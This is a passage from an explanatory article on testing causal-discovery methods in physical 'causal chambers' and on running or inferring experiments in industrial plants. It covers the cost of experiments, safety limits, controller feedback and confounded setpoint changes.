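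An arrow from X to Y in a chamber's reference graph means that setting X changes the distribution of later readings of Y. The researchers drew the arrows from physical knowledge and checked them with randomised experiments. A missing arrow is less certain, since an effect may be too weak to detect. The chambers are also subject to confounding, for instance from the weather, which affects all the barometers at once.

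In the light tunnel, the researchers tested the algorithm GES on 10,000 ordinary observations. A second algorithm, UT-IGSP, also received 1,000 observations from each of several interventions, without labels showing which variable had changed. Both found the strong, roughly linear effects of the lamp's colour settings on the light sensors and the electric current, but had trouble detecting the nonlinear effect of the polarisers' angles and the effects of small extra lights that matter only when the lamp is dim or the polarisers block it. Intervention data therefore don't guarantee that an algorithm will find a cause, particularly one that acts only under certain conditions.

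Results from the chambers also suggest caution about tests on simulated data. A program that searches for formulas recovered the law governing the polarisers every time from artificial data with added noise, but on real measurements it returned different formulas depending on its random starting point. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, 2025) found a similar gap for methods that try to recover underlying causes from raw measurements, because some of them depend on assumptions that did not hold in the real data.

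*Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) used the light tunnel to test what happens when a cause goes unrecorded. In each of its 52 cases, a disturbance had one root cause. When the data included that variable, the existing method RCG scored 100% and the article's new method scored 88%. The researchers then hid the root cause, and the methods had to identify every variable it directly affected. RCG's score fell by 50 points, while the new method still scored 87%. The new method did worse when there were several such variables to find, scoring 63%, but RCG scored only 13%. This resembles the problem of Box's impurity, reproduced on physical equipment with a known answer.

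Gamella and colleagues warn that a method that works in a chamber may not work on larger systems. Failure is more informative, because a method that fails on a wind tunnel with two fans and a hatch is unlikely to do better in a refinery. The wind tunnel has a mode in which the computer adjusts the fans to hold the pressure constant, so researchers could use it to test Kennaway's argument about control loops on a real machine.

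### Time, waste, safety and controllers

Rotari and Kulahci name cost as the main deterrent to experiments in industry, especially in production. Much of that cost comes from the time experiments take. If each run needs two days for the plant to settle and a third day to measure a daily average, an eight-run experiment takes 24 days. The 160 runs of evolutionary operation in the table above would take 480 days.

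An experiment with larger changes takes less time. If the effect is proportional to the change, a step four times as large raises the yield by 2 points instead of half a point. Eight runs can detect that about as reliably as the 160 runs with the smaller step, if engineers already know the plant's normal variation. But the larger step may produce material that can't be sold. Engineers can choose between a small loss of quality for a few weeks and a long experiment with hardly any loss, and the better option depends mostly on how quickly the plant responds.

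Safety further limits which experiments are possible. Engineers will not let a reactor froth over to complete an experimental design, or deliberately load impure material that could cause a runaway reaction. They therefore learn about effects only within the permitted range. A pilot plant may allow a wider range, but its vessels heat and mix differently from full-scale ones.

A controller can undo a test change while the test is running. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) repeats MacGregor's example of a distillation column in which a controller adjusts the reflux, the liquid returned to the top. More reflux makes the product purer, but because of the feedback, it appears to do the opposite in the records. If an engineer raised the reflux as a test and left the purity controller on, the controller would soon remove the extra reflux.

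The engineer can switch the loop to manual for the test, if the plant can tolerate the drift in purity, or leave it on and randomise the setpoint. If the suspected cause is something else, such as feed temperature, its effect may show only in the amount of reflux. Siang and colleagues advise planning such tests in detail with plant staff, including which moves to make and which loops to use.

### Changes the plant makes anyway

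Plant staff also change settings for their own reasons, and some of those changes can serve as experiments. Maintenance logs, shift notes and records of when each loop was in manual mode show when the changes happened, but the engineer also needs to know why.

Comparing yields before and after a heat exchanger is cleaned is fairly informative if the plant cleans it on a fixed date, but biased if the plant cleans it only after an unusually bad batch. If yields vary independently from batch to batch, the expected yield after a bad batch is the mean. A cleaning that had no effect would therefore appear, on average, to raise the yield by two standard deviations if it followed a batch two standard deviations below the mean.

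The other requirement is that nothing else relevant changes at the same time. Maintenance crews usually do several jobs during a shutdown, and if they also replace the catalyst and recalibrate the flow meters, engineers cannot tell from the yield which job made the difference. Comparison with a parallel production line that stayed in operation would at least rule out the weather and the raw material as causes.

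Setpoint changes are often easier to interpret, because only one number changes and the time is known exactly. A change made to meet a customer's order is usually unrelated to the condition of the plant, unlike one made in response to a poor laboratory result. Changes made to save money can still be confounded with operating conditions. For example, a plant that raises its throughput at night because electricity is cheaper also does so when the cooling water is colder.

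Rotari and Kulahci suggest combining several sources of evidence, checking that the supposed cause came before the effect, and looking for the same pattern in many past cases. They point to the dispute over smoking and lung cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected to causal claims made without randomised experiments, while Jerome Cornfield and others argued in 1959 that the accumulated evidence was enough.

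A plant can build a similar case from its own history. If a setpoint had no effect and the yield was equally likely to rise or fall after each change, the yield would rise after all of ten setpoint increases only about once in a thousand times. Such a run would be persuasive if the increases were made for different reasons. But if all ten coincided with a delivery from the same new supplier, the raw material would explain the rises just as well.
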